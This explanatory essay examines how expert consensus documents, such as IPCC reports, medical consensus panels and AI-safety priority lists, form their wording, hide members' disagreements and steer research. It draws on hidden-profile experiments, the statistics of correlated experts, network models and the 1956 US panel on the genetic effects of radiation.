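# How expert consensus documents shape research agendas, and what they hide

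## What consensus documents are and what agreement among experts can show

An expert consensus document states the joint view of a group of specialists. It may summarize what is known, recommend what to do, or propose what to study next. Governments, medical agencies and, more recently, AI researchers have used these documents, usually because someone has to make a decision and cannot read the research literature first. Readers tend to treat them both as reports of what the experts think and as reasons to believe it. They can fail as either, because the wording a group signs depends on the rule for signing as well as on the signers' opinions.

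On the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of group belief, a group holds a claim when its members have openly agreed to let it stand as the group's position, whether or not each of them believes it. *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, a paper from Ghent University, illustrates this with a faculty board that hires a professor. A member who preferred candidate B accepts that candidate A is now the department's choice, and is careful about how she voices her doubts in public. Outsiders see only that the department chose A. Masked disagreement is disagreement among a joint text's authors that its readers cannot see.

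### Four kinds of document

An assessment report reviews existing research for governments without doing new research. The best-known ones come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988. It has 195 member countries, according to the World Meteorological Organization's page *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*. Thousands of experts write its reports unpaid. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Each report opens with a summary for policymakers, a short text that governments approve line by line.

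A consensus conference is a meeting of a few days at which a panel hears evidence on a medical question and writes a joint statement. The US National Institutes of Health ran such meetings on what the Ghent paper calls a court model, with the panel as the jury. Panel members were well regarded in their own fields but did not specialize in the topic and had no financial or career interest in it, so they were not judging their own research.

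A list of research priorities, such as the recent Singapore Consensus on AI safety, makes few claims about the world. It names the questions its authors think a field should work on. A signed statement is a short text that a few people draft and many others endorse. Most signatories never negotiate the wording. Someone who agrees with nine tenths of it appears either as a full supporter or not at all, and readers can't tell from the number of names how many people declined to sign.

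### How a group settles its text

When a group requires unanimity, every member has a veto. Groups that decide by majority vote may or may not let outvoted members publish a minority view, a position that some qualified experts hold but the joint text does not adopt. Some groups let a chair decide the wording after hearing everyone. Others send the text to governments for approval.

The IPCC mixes these rules. Its procedures (IPCC, 2013) distinguish three grades of endorsement. "Approval", which is used for the summaries, means that delegates have discussed and agreed every line. "Adoption" means that they have agreed the text section by section. "Acceptance", which is used for the long chapters, means that governments consider the material comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through its wording. The panel comes closer to the chair's rule for its shorter technical papers,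 because the authors finish the text in consultation with an elected Bureau, which acts as an editorial board and can put a differing view in a footnote.

Under the IPCC (2013) principles, the panel "shall use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If it cannot agree on a report, it must explain the differing views and record them on request. Governments seldom use this option, and De Pryck and Hulme (2022) note in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that formal minority reports on the summaries are rare.

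The need for consensus can also stop a body from deciding. In October 2026 the IPCC's chair suspended a session in Addis Ababa because governments could not agree when the next three working group reports should appear. It was the sixth failure in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), the dispute is over whether to finish all three in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, or to spread them over 2028 and 2029. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that governments agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December but left the dates open.

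More often the group does produce a text, but the need for unanimity weakens its wording. Suppose a town on a river asks five engineers what height of flood it should prepare for, and their individual answers would be 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 metres. The town wants a single recommendation of the form "at least so many metres" that all five will sign. The first engineer thinks 3 metres is enough and will not sign "at least 4", so the strongest statement they can all sign is "at least 3 metres". All five believe it, but four think that preparing for only 3 metres would be a mistake, and one of those four thinks it would leave the town nine metres short.

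A majority of the engineers, those who said 5, 7 and 12, would have voted for "at least 5 metres". A chair might have taken the average, 6.2. Adding engineers cannot strengthen a claim that requires unanimity. A sixth who said 20 would leave it at 3 metres, while one who said 2 would lower it to 2. The result is lowest-common-denominator wording, weak enough for every party to accept. Readers can't infer the individual estimates from it, since five engineers who all favoured 3 metres would have signed the same statement. It also omits the estimate of 12 metres, which the town most needed to hear about if walls are cheap and floods kill.

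The engineers could get around this by bargaining and letting "5 metres" stand as the group's position, which would give the town a more useful number but hide the disagreement. Or they could publish all five figures, which is the idea behind expert elicitation, a procedure that collects each expert's own estimates or probabilities and then reports or combines them. Observers of the IPCC disagree about which approach its texts resemble. De Pryck and Hulme quote one description of the panel's consensus as a lowest common denominator and another of it as covering the full range of expert opinion.

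Priority lists grow because they include every member's contributions, whereas factual claims shrink because every member can veto them. If the same five engineers each add three items to a list of what the town should study, it may run to fifteen, including river gauges, the old dam upstream, soil, rainfall models and evacuation routes. Nobody has a reason to object, since removing a colleague's item makes an enemy and gains little, while keeping it commits no money. All five can sign the list sincerely, but a town that can pay for two studies still does not know which two to choose. To rank the items, the group would have to tell some of its members that their subject comes last.

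### When agreement is evidence of truth

Suppose instead that all five engineers had said 5 metres from the start. Whether their agreement should make the town trust the figure more depends on why they agree. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a consensus is good evidence when shared knowledge is the best explanation of it. The other possible explanations are that the experts are right by luck, that a bias or misleading evidence leads everyone to the same answer, or that they agree for a purpose, such as to keep their profession's standing or win material support. Miller gives three conditions that together make these other explanations unlikely.

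Miller calls the first condition social calibration, which means that the parties must use the same standards of evidence and share enough of their basic terms to be agreeing about the same thing. Two engineers who both say "5 metres" are making different claims if one means the flood that comes once in a century and the other means the highest flood on record. Miller's real-world example is the document of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo. According to the account he cites, its drafters standardised demographic data across many countries but left terms such as "reproductive rights" and "family planning" open to interpretation, so that parties who disagreed could act as if they agreed. The parties need not agree on everything to meet the condition. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics means but use the same mathematics, and their consensus covers what the mathematics predicts.

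The next condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that different kinds of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion, and the group must not ignore or suppress contrary evidence. If five engineers all read the same faulty gauge, they have only one piece of evidence. If one used the gauge, another the silt layers on the bank and a third the parish records, their agreement would be hard to explain unless 5 metres were about right.

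Agreement among a large and varied group of experts does not guarantee that they are right. Aviezer Tucker argues that when such a group agrees without coercion, shared knowledge is the best explanation, because people with so many different biases would be unlikely to converge otherwise. Miller's counterexample is stomach ulcers, which medical researchers agreed for about thirty years from the mid-1950s were caused by excess acid. Several separate pressures favoured this wrong answer. A prominent scientist had seemed to refute the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology made it implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to support the bacterial theory, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for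 the work.

The remaining condition is social diversity, which Miller defends with a thought experiment. Epidemiologists and chemists, using quite different methods, all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but it turns out that tobacco companies paid for every study. The findings still fit together as well as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the fit. The same would be true of five engineers paid by a firm that sells 5-metre barriers. One objection is that science produced good theories for centuries while it excluded most of humanity. Miller replies that diversity is a matter of degree, and that some of those old agreements deserved less trust than they got. He gives examples, such as biologists who overlooked the egg's active role in fertilisation, but these examples do not show how much diversity is enough.

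A consensus that fails the conditions may still be true, but it adds nothing to the evidence behind it, so a reader has to examine that evidence directly. De Pryck and Hulme think the IPCC is a hard case for all three conditions, because it spans disciplines with different standards of proof and chooses authors partly by nationality.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed. This finding concerns numerical forecasts under uncertainty, and probably applies less to a claim such as "bacteria cause ulcers", which many kinds of evidence can support.

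### How many experts a hundred experts are

Part of this can be put in a formula. Suppose each of N experts estimates a quantity, and each estimate misses the truth by a random error of variance s². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of s²/N, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is s²[r + (1 − r)/N], which never falls below r times s². Set this equal to s²/n, solve for n, and the result is the effective number of experts:

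n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

A group of k experts with an average correlation of ρ carries as much information as n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent experts. The formula goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). For a hundred experts and an average correlation of 0.3, n is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3.

| Experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
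|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of r, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent experts, and even a fairly small group gets close to that limit. In 2009 the Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd defended climate science as the conclusion of 4,000 scientists. At a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, 4,000 scientists are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and so are 100. The case for human influence on the climate is strong because of the evidence, and the number of scientists who endorse it adds very little.

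Measured values of r are hard to find. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects correlations between experts' judgements: 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, which these figures overstate because judgements that track the truth also correlate with one another. Measuring the correlation between errors requires knowing the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures it for nine AI language models, using test items with known labels. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5 per cent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

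Correlated errors do the most damage when they make every expert wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of fourteen advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they err independently, all fourteen are wrong on about one question in twenty million. With a correlation of 0.5 in the model that generates their answers, all fourteen are wrong on about one in 66, and anyone who sees only their verdicts would take the agreement for certainty.

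Experts' errors correlate because experts see the same data, train in the same places and use the same methods. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the overlap in the underlying information matters most. They also cite Robin Hogarth's result that adding a panel member who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding the best remaining individual. This is the statistical counterpart of Miller's diversity condition.

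The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from expert to expert. Averaging does not reduce a bias shared by the whole profession, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out, so 3.3 may make the group look better than it is. The formula also assumes that experts simply submit estimates, whereas the experts who write a consensus document argue with each other for months. Argument makes their views more dependent and may also make them better, a question that psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

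### How a document steers research

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field treats as worth studying and funding. A consensus document can change it most directly through funding calls. An official choosing between proposals needs a defensible reason, and "the experts' joint report names this as a gap" is a good one. The Ghent paper lists directions for future research among the questions that the American medical panels routinely answered, and the WMO credits the IPCC with guiding where further research is needed.

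Citations shape research agendas more slowly. Researchers open papers and grant applications by citing the authoritative report, and they describe their projects in the report's terms because reviewers will recognise those terms. A topic is easier to justify if it has its own chapter in the report rather than a footnote.

Shared definitions and scenarios may have the widest influence, since people can adopt them without agreeing with anything. Once many countries collect population data in one format, as they did after Cairo, researchers study what the format records. Climate modellers likewise run common emissions scenarios so they can compare results, and they run fewer simulations of futures that the scenarios leave out.

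Consensus documents can also close questions. *Governmental Approval* notes that once governments have approved a sentence in an IPCC summary, people generally expect that nobody will reopen it in other UN negotiations. Documents close questions less firmly among scientists. For years the IPCC put the climate's sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. That range "anchored" the policy debate, in the phrase De Pryck and Hulme take from an earlier study. Closing a settled question frees people and money for others, but researchers can also close a question too early, as the ulcer researchers did without any official document.

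If a field grows after a report appears, that is weak evidence that the report caused the growth. The experts who write priority lists often also advise funders, so a list may describe funding that was already planned. A funding call that cites the report by name is better evidence, and a change in spending that did not occur in neighbouring fields without such a report is better still.

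## Experiments and models of groups that have to agree

Nobody can rerun a real expert panel with different members or rules, so it is hard to tell whether months of arguing over a joint text bring the panel closer to the truth. Psychologists can make that comparison with small groups of students, and a team in England made it with working doctors. Philosophers have simulated a whole research field, because nobody can rerun one.

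### Facts that only one member knows

A panel is worth convening because its members know different things. To see whether groups use this advantage, Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four psychology students choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In 18 of the groups every student read all of this. In another 21 each student read only part of it, and the researchers chose the parts so that B would look better than A to all four:

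| | A's good points | A's bad points | B's good points | B's bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1 and 2 | all 4 | all 4 | 1 |
| Student 2 | 3 and 4 | all 4 | all 4 | 2 |
| Student 3 | 5 and 6 | all 4 | all 4 | 3 |
| Student 4 | 7 and 8 | all 4 | all 4 | 4 |
| The group together | all 8 | all 4 | all 4 | all 4 |

A student who subtracts the bad points from the good ones gets −2 for A and +3 for B. Doing the same with everything the group knows gives +4 for A and 0 for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the members can find the best option only by combining their separate facts. The students had a fair chance to do so, since the experimenters had told them that other members might have information they lacked.

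When everyone had read everything, 83 per cent of groups chose A. Only 24 per cent of the groups with the hidden profile did, and the figure fell to 18 per cent when the researchers added groups in which half the members leaned towards B and half towards C. Discussion tended to entrench the error. In the 21 groups, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards. Students also remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion than before, although most had read those points at the start. Seven groups with a hidden profile did choose A, and each happened to include at least two students who had favoured A from the beginning.

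Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each student has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she has read, a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to recall and mention whatever supports the option they already prefer. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed made any difference to how well they chose.

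The result held up when Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. The same summary notes that larger groups talk for longer and spend more of that time on what everyone already knows. So a bigger panel brings in more separate facts but may not hear more of them.

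*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups choose better when they are encouraged to share more information. In the experiment, 281 groups of five adults had ten minutes in an online chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message urging them to share what they knew, and others had a human or an AI facilitator. Groups with the AI facilitator, GPT-4o (now an old model), brought up about three more facts than groups without help, mainly because it asked quiet members to speak. Their choices showed no clear improvement. Between 21 and 31 per cent of groups in each condition picked the best city, and the differences between the four conditions were within what chance would produce.

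Of the AI-assisted groups, 23 per cent chose the best city, but 63 per cent would have done so if they had simply counted the good and bad points raised in their own chat. Much of the failure therefore came after the facts had been shared. The groups' choices followed what they learned about the city they had initially favoured much more closely than what they learned about the better one. Only about a quarter of all the groups chose well, yet in 254 of the 281 groups every member reported the same decision, and members generally rated their discussions as productive.

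Groups of AI agents have a similar weakness. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the hidden profile into a benchmark for them, and *Consilience* (2026) describes recent work in which such groups reproduce many of the human failures. This suggests that shyness and career worries don't fully explain the failures in people, although the models learned from human writing.

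The researchers built these tasks so that the common facts would mislead, so the results don't show that real panels go wrong four times out of five. Where the facts that only one member knows point the same way as the common ones, a group can ignore them and still be right. The students and online volunteers also had little at stake and little time, whereas experts writing an assessment report have months, exchange drafts and usually know which colleague is the specialist on what. But these experts have often defended a position in print for years, while the preferences that misled the laboratory groups were only minutes old. The experiments are better evidence about the mechanism than about its frequency. If only one of the river town's five engineers has studied the silt, the others may agree on 5 metres without taking it into account.

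### Dissent that is wrong and still useful

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is known for the idea that dissenters improve a group's thinking even when they are mistaken, because the others have to reconsider the question. Stasser and Titus similarly expected that disagreement in the groups they had split between B and C would lead members to examine the options more closely and discover A. Only 12 per cent of those groups chose A, which was no better than the groups that leaned towards B together.

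Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found the effect in a bigger experiment, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, which gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four applicants. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same inferior applicant hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out divided did so significantly more often, even when no member had initially favoured the best applicant, and more often still when one had. It made no difference whether there was a single dissenter or three people with three different favourites. The gain came mostly from more intense discussion, and to a smaller extent from less biased discussion. Stasser and Titus had only 17 divided groups that reached a decision, which may have been too few to detect the effect, though the tasks differed as well.

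If no one in a group dissents, the chair could appoint a devil's advocate. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. The groups with an advocate also had more personal friction, which could make their decisions harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

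These studies concern disagreement during the discussion, whereas a minority view is published afterward. A panel that starts out divided and ends with a unanimous text may have gained the full benefit of dissent, but its readers see no trace of the disagreement. A panel whose members agreed before they met can produce the same text. To tell the two apart, a reader would need to know what the members thought at the start.

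### Panels of doctors

Experiments on clinical guidelines come closer to real consensus documents, because the participants are professionals judging questions from their own work. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment with 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals in England, divided into 16 groups. They rated how appropriate four treatments were: antidepressants, cognitive behavioural therapy and two other psychological therapies. The patients in the scenarios had irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome or chronic back pain. Each participant rated the treatments alone, attended a facilitated meeting, and then rated them again.

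The experimenters varied whether groups consisted only of general practitioners or included specialists, whether they received a review of the research, and whether they had to assume realistic health-care budgets or could assume ideal ones. The groups' judgements agreed with the research evidence in 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. Agreement with the evidence was more likely in groups that had the literature review, in groups of general practitioners alone, and when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed. The budget assumption had no effect. Recordings of four meetings showed participants weighing the research against their clinical experience and their opinion of research in general.

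The panels moved towards the evidence when they were shown it, but they did not always follow it. That need not be a fault, since a trial may have excluded patients like those a doctor sees every week. But a reader who assumed that the panel's recommendations matched the trial results would have been wrong in about half of these scenarios.

Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, looked for patterns across 22 comparisons of members within groups and 30 comparisons between groups. Specialty was the only characteristic that clearly mattered. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't, and people whose own work will be judged by a set of performance criteria are more critical of those criteria. Country showed no clear pattern. Whoever picks a panel's members can therefore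 tilt its conclusion, even if every member is honest and well informed.

Hutchings and Raine recommend panels drawn from several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinion. But in the English experiment, mixed groups agreed with the research less often than the general practitioners did on their own. The specialists may have favoured the kinds of treatment they provide, which would be consistent with the review. Including several specialties protects a panel against what one profession overlooks, but it can also introduce the biases of the others.

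### Does anonymity help?

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. They never meet, so they can't defer to the most senior person in the room. The main alternative is the nominal group, which the English doctors used. Its members give private ratings, hold a structured meeting and then rate privately again. Murphy, Black and colleagues (1998), in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, count both among the three main formal approaches in health care.

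*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006) compared four Delphi groups with four nominal groups, using a total of 213 general practitioners and mental health professionals. The Delphi ratings were more reliable, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 compared with 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is presumably because the outcome of a meeting depends a good deal on who says what. The two methods did not clearly differ in how often their ratings matched the research evidence. The odds ratio was 1.13, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.61, so either method could still have a moderate advantage.

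The nominal groups also ended in closer agreement, but pressure from meeting face to face can explain at most part of the difference. They had already agreed more closely in the first round, when every participant in both kinds of group filled in a postal questionnaire alone.

Delphi keeps participants anonymous but still tells them what everybody else thinks. That can be enough to make people conform, and in *Beliefs and Social Networks* the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) explains why with a bag of marbles. Each person draws three marbles in private and then announces whether the bag holds more red or more blue. The first person says red, so she must have drawn at least two reds. The second has drawn two blues and a red. Together their marbles are either three of each or four reds and two blues, so red is the better guess and he says red. The third person hears "red" twice and reasons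 in much the same way. Soon everyone is saying red, even if most of the marbles drawn are blue, and nobody has been timid or irrational. Economists call this an information cascade. Groups in laboratory experiments largely behave as the theory predicts, and they do better when someone stubbornly announces what his own marbles show.

A panel that goes round the table asking for opinions runs this risk. Delphi avoids it in the first round, because participants answer before hearing from anyone else. In later rounds they see the group's answers, and other experiments that Zollman reviews suggest they will move towards those answers. Many people placed in a network adopt the view of the majority around them, and people fail to discount opinions that reach them more than once. Delphi has the advantage of giving everyone the same summary, whereas in networks where some people have more connections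 than others, the group's estimate drifts towards the first guesses of the well connected.

Delphi therefore probably produces some conformity, though the English comparison did not test for it. A proper test would show some participants a false summary of the group's answers and measure how far they moved toward it. Until someone runs this test on the panel in question, the first-round answers are the best guide to how many independent opinions there were, and convergence over the later rounds adds little evidence that the answer is right.

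### When everyone hears the bad news

All these experiments end when the group decides. In science the decision also determines which evidence anyone collects next, and a field that drops a method early may never find out that it was the better one. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers. They already know how well the old treatment works, so further work on it teaches them nothing about how the new one compares. Each estimates the probability that the new treatment is better and works on whichever treatment he or she thinks more promising. At the start, two of them, C and D, are working on the new one.

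The new treatment is better, but C and D both have bad luck and get results that count slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, each bad result a researcher hears about multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with a probability of 0.66 that the new treatment is better, which is odds of 1.94. After two bad results her odds are 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and she gives up. If she had known only about her own result, her probability would still be 0.56 and she would have carried on.

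| Researcher | At the start | If all share their results | If nobody shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If they share, all four fall below 0.5 and work on the old treatment from then on, although each has reasoned correctly from all the evidence available. They get no new evidence about the other treatment, so they can't discover the mistake. The chance that both experiments mislead in this way is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

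To see whether this depended on the example, Zollman simulated communities of up to about a dozen scientists with random starting beliefs. In some communities everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the scientists were arranged in a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results. He ran each arrangement 10,000 times, stopping each run when everyone had either abandoned the new method or become almost certain that it was better. The circle found the truth more often, but the fully connected community was much faster when it did find it. Among all networks of six scientists, those with fewer links tended to do better. In a sparse network, a run of bad results discourages only the scientists nearby, so someone further away keeps working on the method long enough to correct the mistaken impression that it is worse.

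One negative finding in 1954 helped discourage the whole field of ulcer research from pursuing the bacterial theory. A consensus document could have the same effect, because it is meant to inform everyone at once about the state of the evidence.

How worrying this is depends on the numbers in the simulation. In Zollman's version, the old method works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of the model with other values. With ten scientists who each made 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points once the new method worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. In a larger community of 100 scientists, a fully connected network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs, even with success rates as close as Zollman's.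 The circle found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20, a delay few fields would accept for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only where learning is hard, which in this model means few researchers, small batches of data and methods of nearly equal merit. Nobody knows which real fields meet those conditions. Climate science seems far from meeting them, since it has thousands of researchers and many kinds of data, but a young field with a few dozen people and noisy results could come close. Experiments with people offer some support for the conclusion. Rosenstock and colleagues cite one in which less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder search problems, and Zollman's 2025 review describes another in which a partly connected network made smaller errors than a complete one. By then,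 Zollman thought there was no single answer to whether more connections help.

In a different model, presented in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022), close connection has another drawback, because people who can watch others experiment have less reason to experiment themselves. Isolating researchers is still a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community can share all its data and avoid settling too early, as long as some members keep exploring the less promising method or everyone demands more evidence before dropping it. A funder could apply this by accepting a consensus document's judgment about which approach looks best and still paying a few groups to work on the other one.

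## The 1956 American panel on the genetic effects of radiation

In June 1956, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences published a unanimous report on radiation and heredity. Transcripts of the panel's meetings and many of its members' letters survive, so readers can find out what the members thought before they agreed, which is seldom possible with a unanimous report.

### The question and the dose limit

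In the early 1950s, nuclear weapons tests were spreading radioactive fallout, and Americans argued about whether it would harm their descendants. The Rockefeller Foundation proposed and paid for a study, and the Academy set up six panels. The genetics panel had to judge how much inherited damage radiation would do and how much exposure the country should allow. Its chairman, Warren Weaver, was a mathematician and a foundation official. The other fifteen members included Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on X-rays and mutation, James Crow of Wisconsin, James Neel of Michigan, and William Russell, who studied mutations in mice at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

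The panel held that any dose, however small, can cause mutations, and that their number rises in proportion to the total dose the reproductive cells receive. Scientists now call this the linear no-threshold model. The panel recommended that Americans receive on average no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources between conception and age 30, a limit it called "reasonable (not harmless, mind you, but reasonable)". (The roentgen is an old unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays, and 10 roentgens is a little under 100 milligray.) Over the same period, natural background radiation gave people about 4.3 roentgens and medical X-rays about 3, while fallout at the rate of weapons testing at the time would give about 0.1.

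The panel used visible defects to show what 10 roentgens would do. About 2 per cent of American babies had a defect of simple genetic origin, which meant 2 million among the next 100 million births. The doubling dose is the amount of radiation that causes as many mutations as occur naturally. If every generation received it, the 2 million would eventually become 4 million, with about 200,000 of the extra cases in the first generation. The panel estimated that 10 roentgens would cause 50,000 extra cases in the first generation, which implies a doubling dose of 40 roentgens. But it also said the doubling dose could be anything from 5 to 150 roentgens. It did not work out the extra cases at those extremes, which by the same arithmetic would be 400,000 and about 13,000.

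Muller preferred to count every mutation, visible or not. A harmful mutation persists until some carrier dies early or fails to have children, so he thought the number of mutations measured the total harm. *Of Epistemes and Insects* quotes Crow's recollection that the panel's major disagreement was over this method. Many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with reproductive success. As a compromise, the panel included both methods in its report and stated that geneticists differed about which was better.

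### Twelve geneticists and six printed estimates

At a meeting in Chicago in February 1956, Weaver asked the panel's geneticists to work separately on a problem like Muller's: if everyone in the United States received 10 roentgens once, how many mutations would pass to the next generation? Each was to give a best estimate, a minimum and a maximum. Weaver thought close agreement would raise public confidence in the panel. He gave them about a month, and Crow then collected the answers.

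Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, compared the surviving answers with the printed report. According to *LNTgate* (Calabrese, 2017), nine of the twelve geneticists sent detailed estimates, and Crow left out the three lowest, which came from Milislav Demerec, Berwind Kaufmann and Sewall Wright. The other three geneticists, Neel, Tracy Sonneborn and Clarence Little, had declined to give figures. Neel told Weaver that the basis for such figures was so uncertain that supplying any would violate his obligation to society as a scientist.

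| | Members' papers, according to Calabrese | Printed report |
|---|---|---|
| Geneticists who considered the problem | 12 | 6 |
| Declined to estimate | 3 | Not mentioned |
| Sent estimates | 9 | 6 |
| Best estimates | Widely scattered | Four close to 5 million, two within a factor of 2 of it |
| Maximum divided by minimum, for the six | 312 (median), 756 (mean) | About 100 |

The discrepancy in the last row is smaller than it looks. The panel wrote that each member's minimum was about a tenth of the best estimate and the maximum about ten times it, so the ratio of maximum to minimum was about 100. A ratio of 312, if symmetrical, means a factor of about 18 in each direction instead of 10. Calabrese usually quotes the mean, which very wide ranges pull upwards. Leaving out the three low answers seems a more serious distortion, because they came from a third of those who answered and put the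 damage lower than any estimate the panel used.

Crow's reason, given in a letter to Weaver on 29 March 1956, was that the limits on the estimates were "so wide that the readers will, I believe, not have any confidence" in them. A majority of the panel then voted not to release the individual figures. The members had used different methods and assumptions, so Crow may also have thought some answers were not comparable with the rest, but the panel could have explained that to its readers.

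Some members were also thinking about research funding. Weaver told the Chicago meeting that he would seek "a very substantial amount" of support for genetics if the panel ended with a real case for it. In 1957 Demerec wrote to Theodosius Dobzhansky, who joined the successor panel, that he found it hard to keep a straight face when people talked of the tremendous dangers of irradiation. Dobzhansky answered that for the sake of genetics research they were both "willing to stretch a point when necessary". These letters were written the year after the report, so they are poor evidence of why Crow dropped the estimates. But Demerec's remark fits his low estimate, which the report left out.

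The panel warned in its report that calculations of this kind satisfied no geneticist, that some found them meaningless, and that they required too many assumptions. A careful reader could have guessed at the dispute over method, but not at the refusals or the missing answers. In 1991 even Bentley Glass, a panel member, recalled that Weaver had sent everyone to their hotel rooms to calculate and that they returned the next day in close agreement, but the transcripts record nothing of the kind.

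### Why experts might hide a disagreement

In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher and historian John Beatty used the panel to explain why honest specialists might conceal their disagreements. He distinguishes between a committee reporting its members' separate opinions and jointly accepting one position. Members who jointly accept a position agree, at least implicitly, to withhold some information about who doubts it and how much. Lay readers cannot check the evidence, so they rely on the committee because they take its members to be experts. If the members openly contest one another's knowledge, those readers may wonder whether anyone on the committee knows enough to answer the question.

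Experts with a good record on public questions can survive such doubts by pointing to their past successes. Those with no record, or a poor one, may have to play down their disagreements to win the public's confidence. The geneticists of 1956 seem to have been in this second group, since by their own account research on radiation and human heredity had barely begun. Beatty also considers a paternalistic reason for experts to speak with one voice, which is that it is good for the public, as united parents are supposedly good for children.

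This explains why the panel masked its disagreements, but doesn't justify it. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post about Beatty's article, asks whether readers may infer that experts who hide their disagreements have a bad record or know less than they pretend. Readers would find that inference hard to apply, because a committee that really agrees publishes the same kind of text. In Gilbert's sense, a group believes what its members jointly accept, so Neel could sign a report containing an estimate he had refused to make, and his signature is little evidence of what he thought of the number.

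In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore proposed a more open version, which they call deliberative acceptance. Members debate the question, and those who remain unconvinced let the majority's position stand because their objections have had a serious hearing. The group also reports that some members still disagree. Beatty and Moore think a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation, which is better when it includes a minority the others could not dismiss. Under this rule, the 1956 panel could have kept its 10-roentgen limit and published all nine estimates, along with the reasons why the other three members gave none. Outsiders would have learned much more about what the members thought, although they would still have had to take the panel's word that the hearing was fair.

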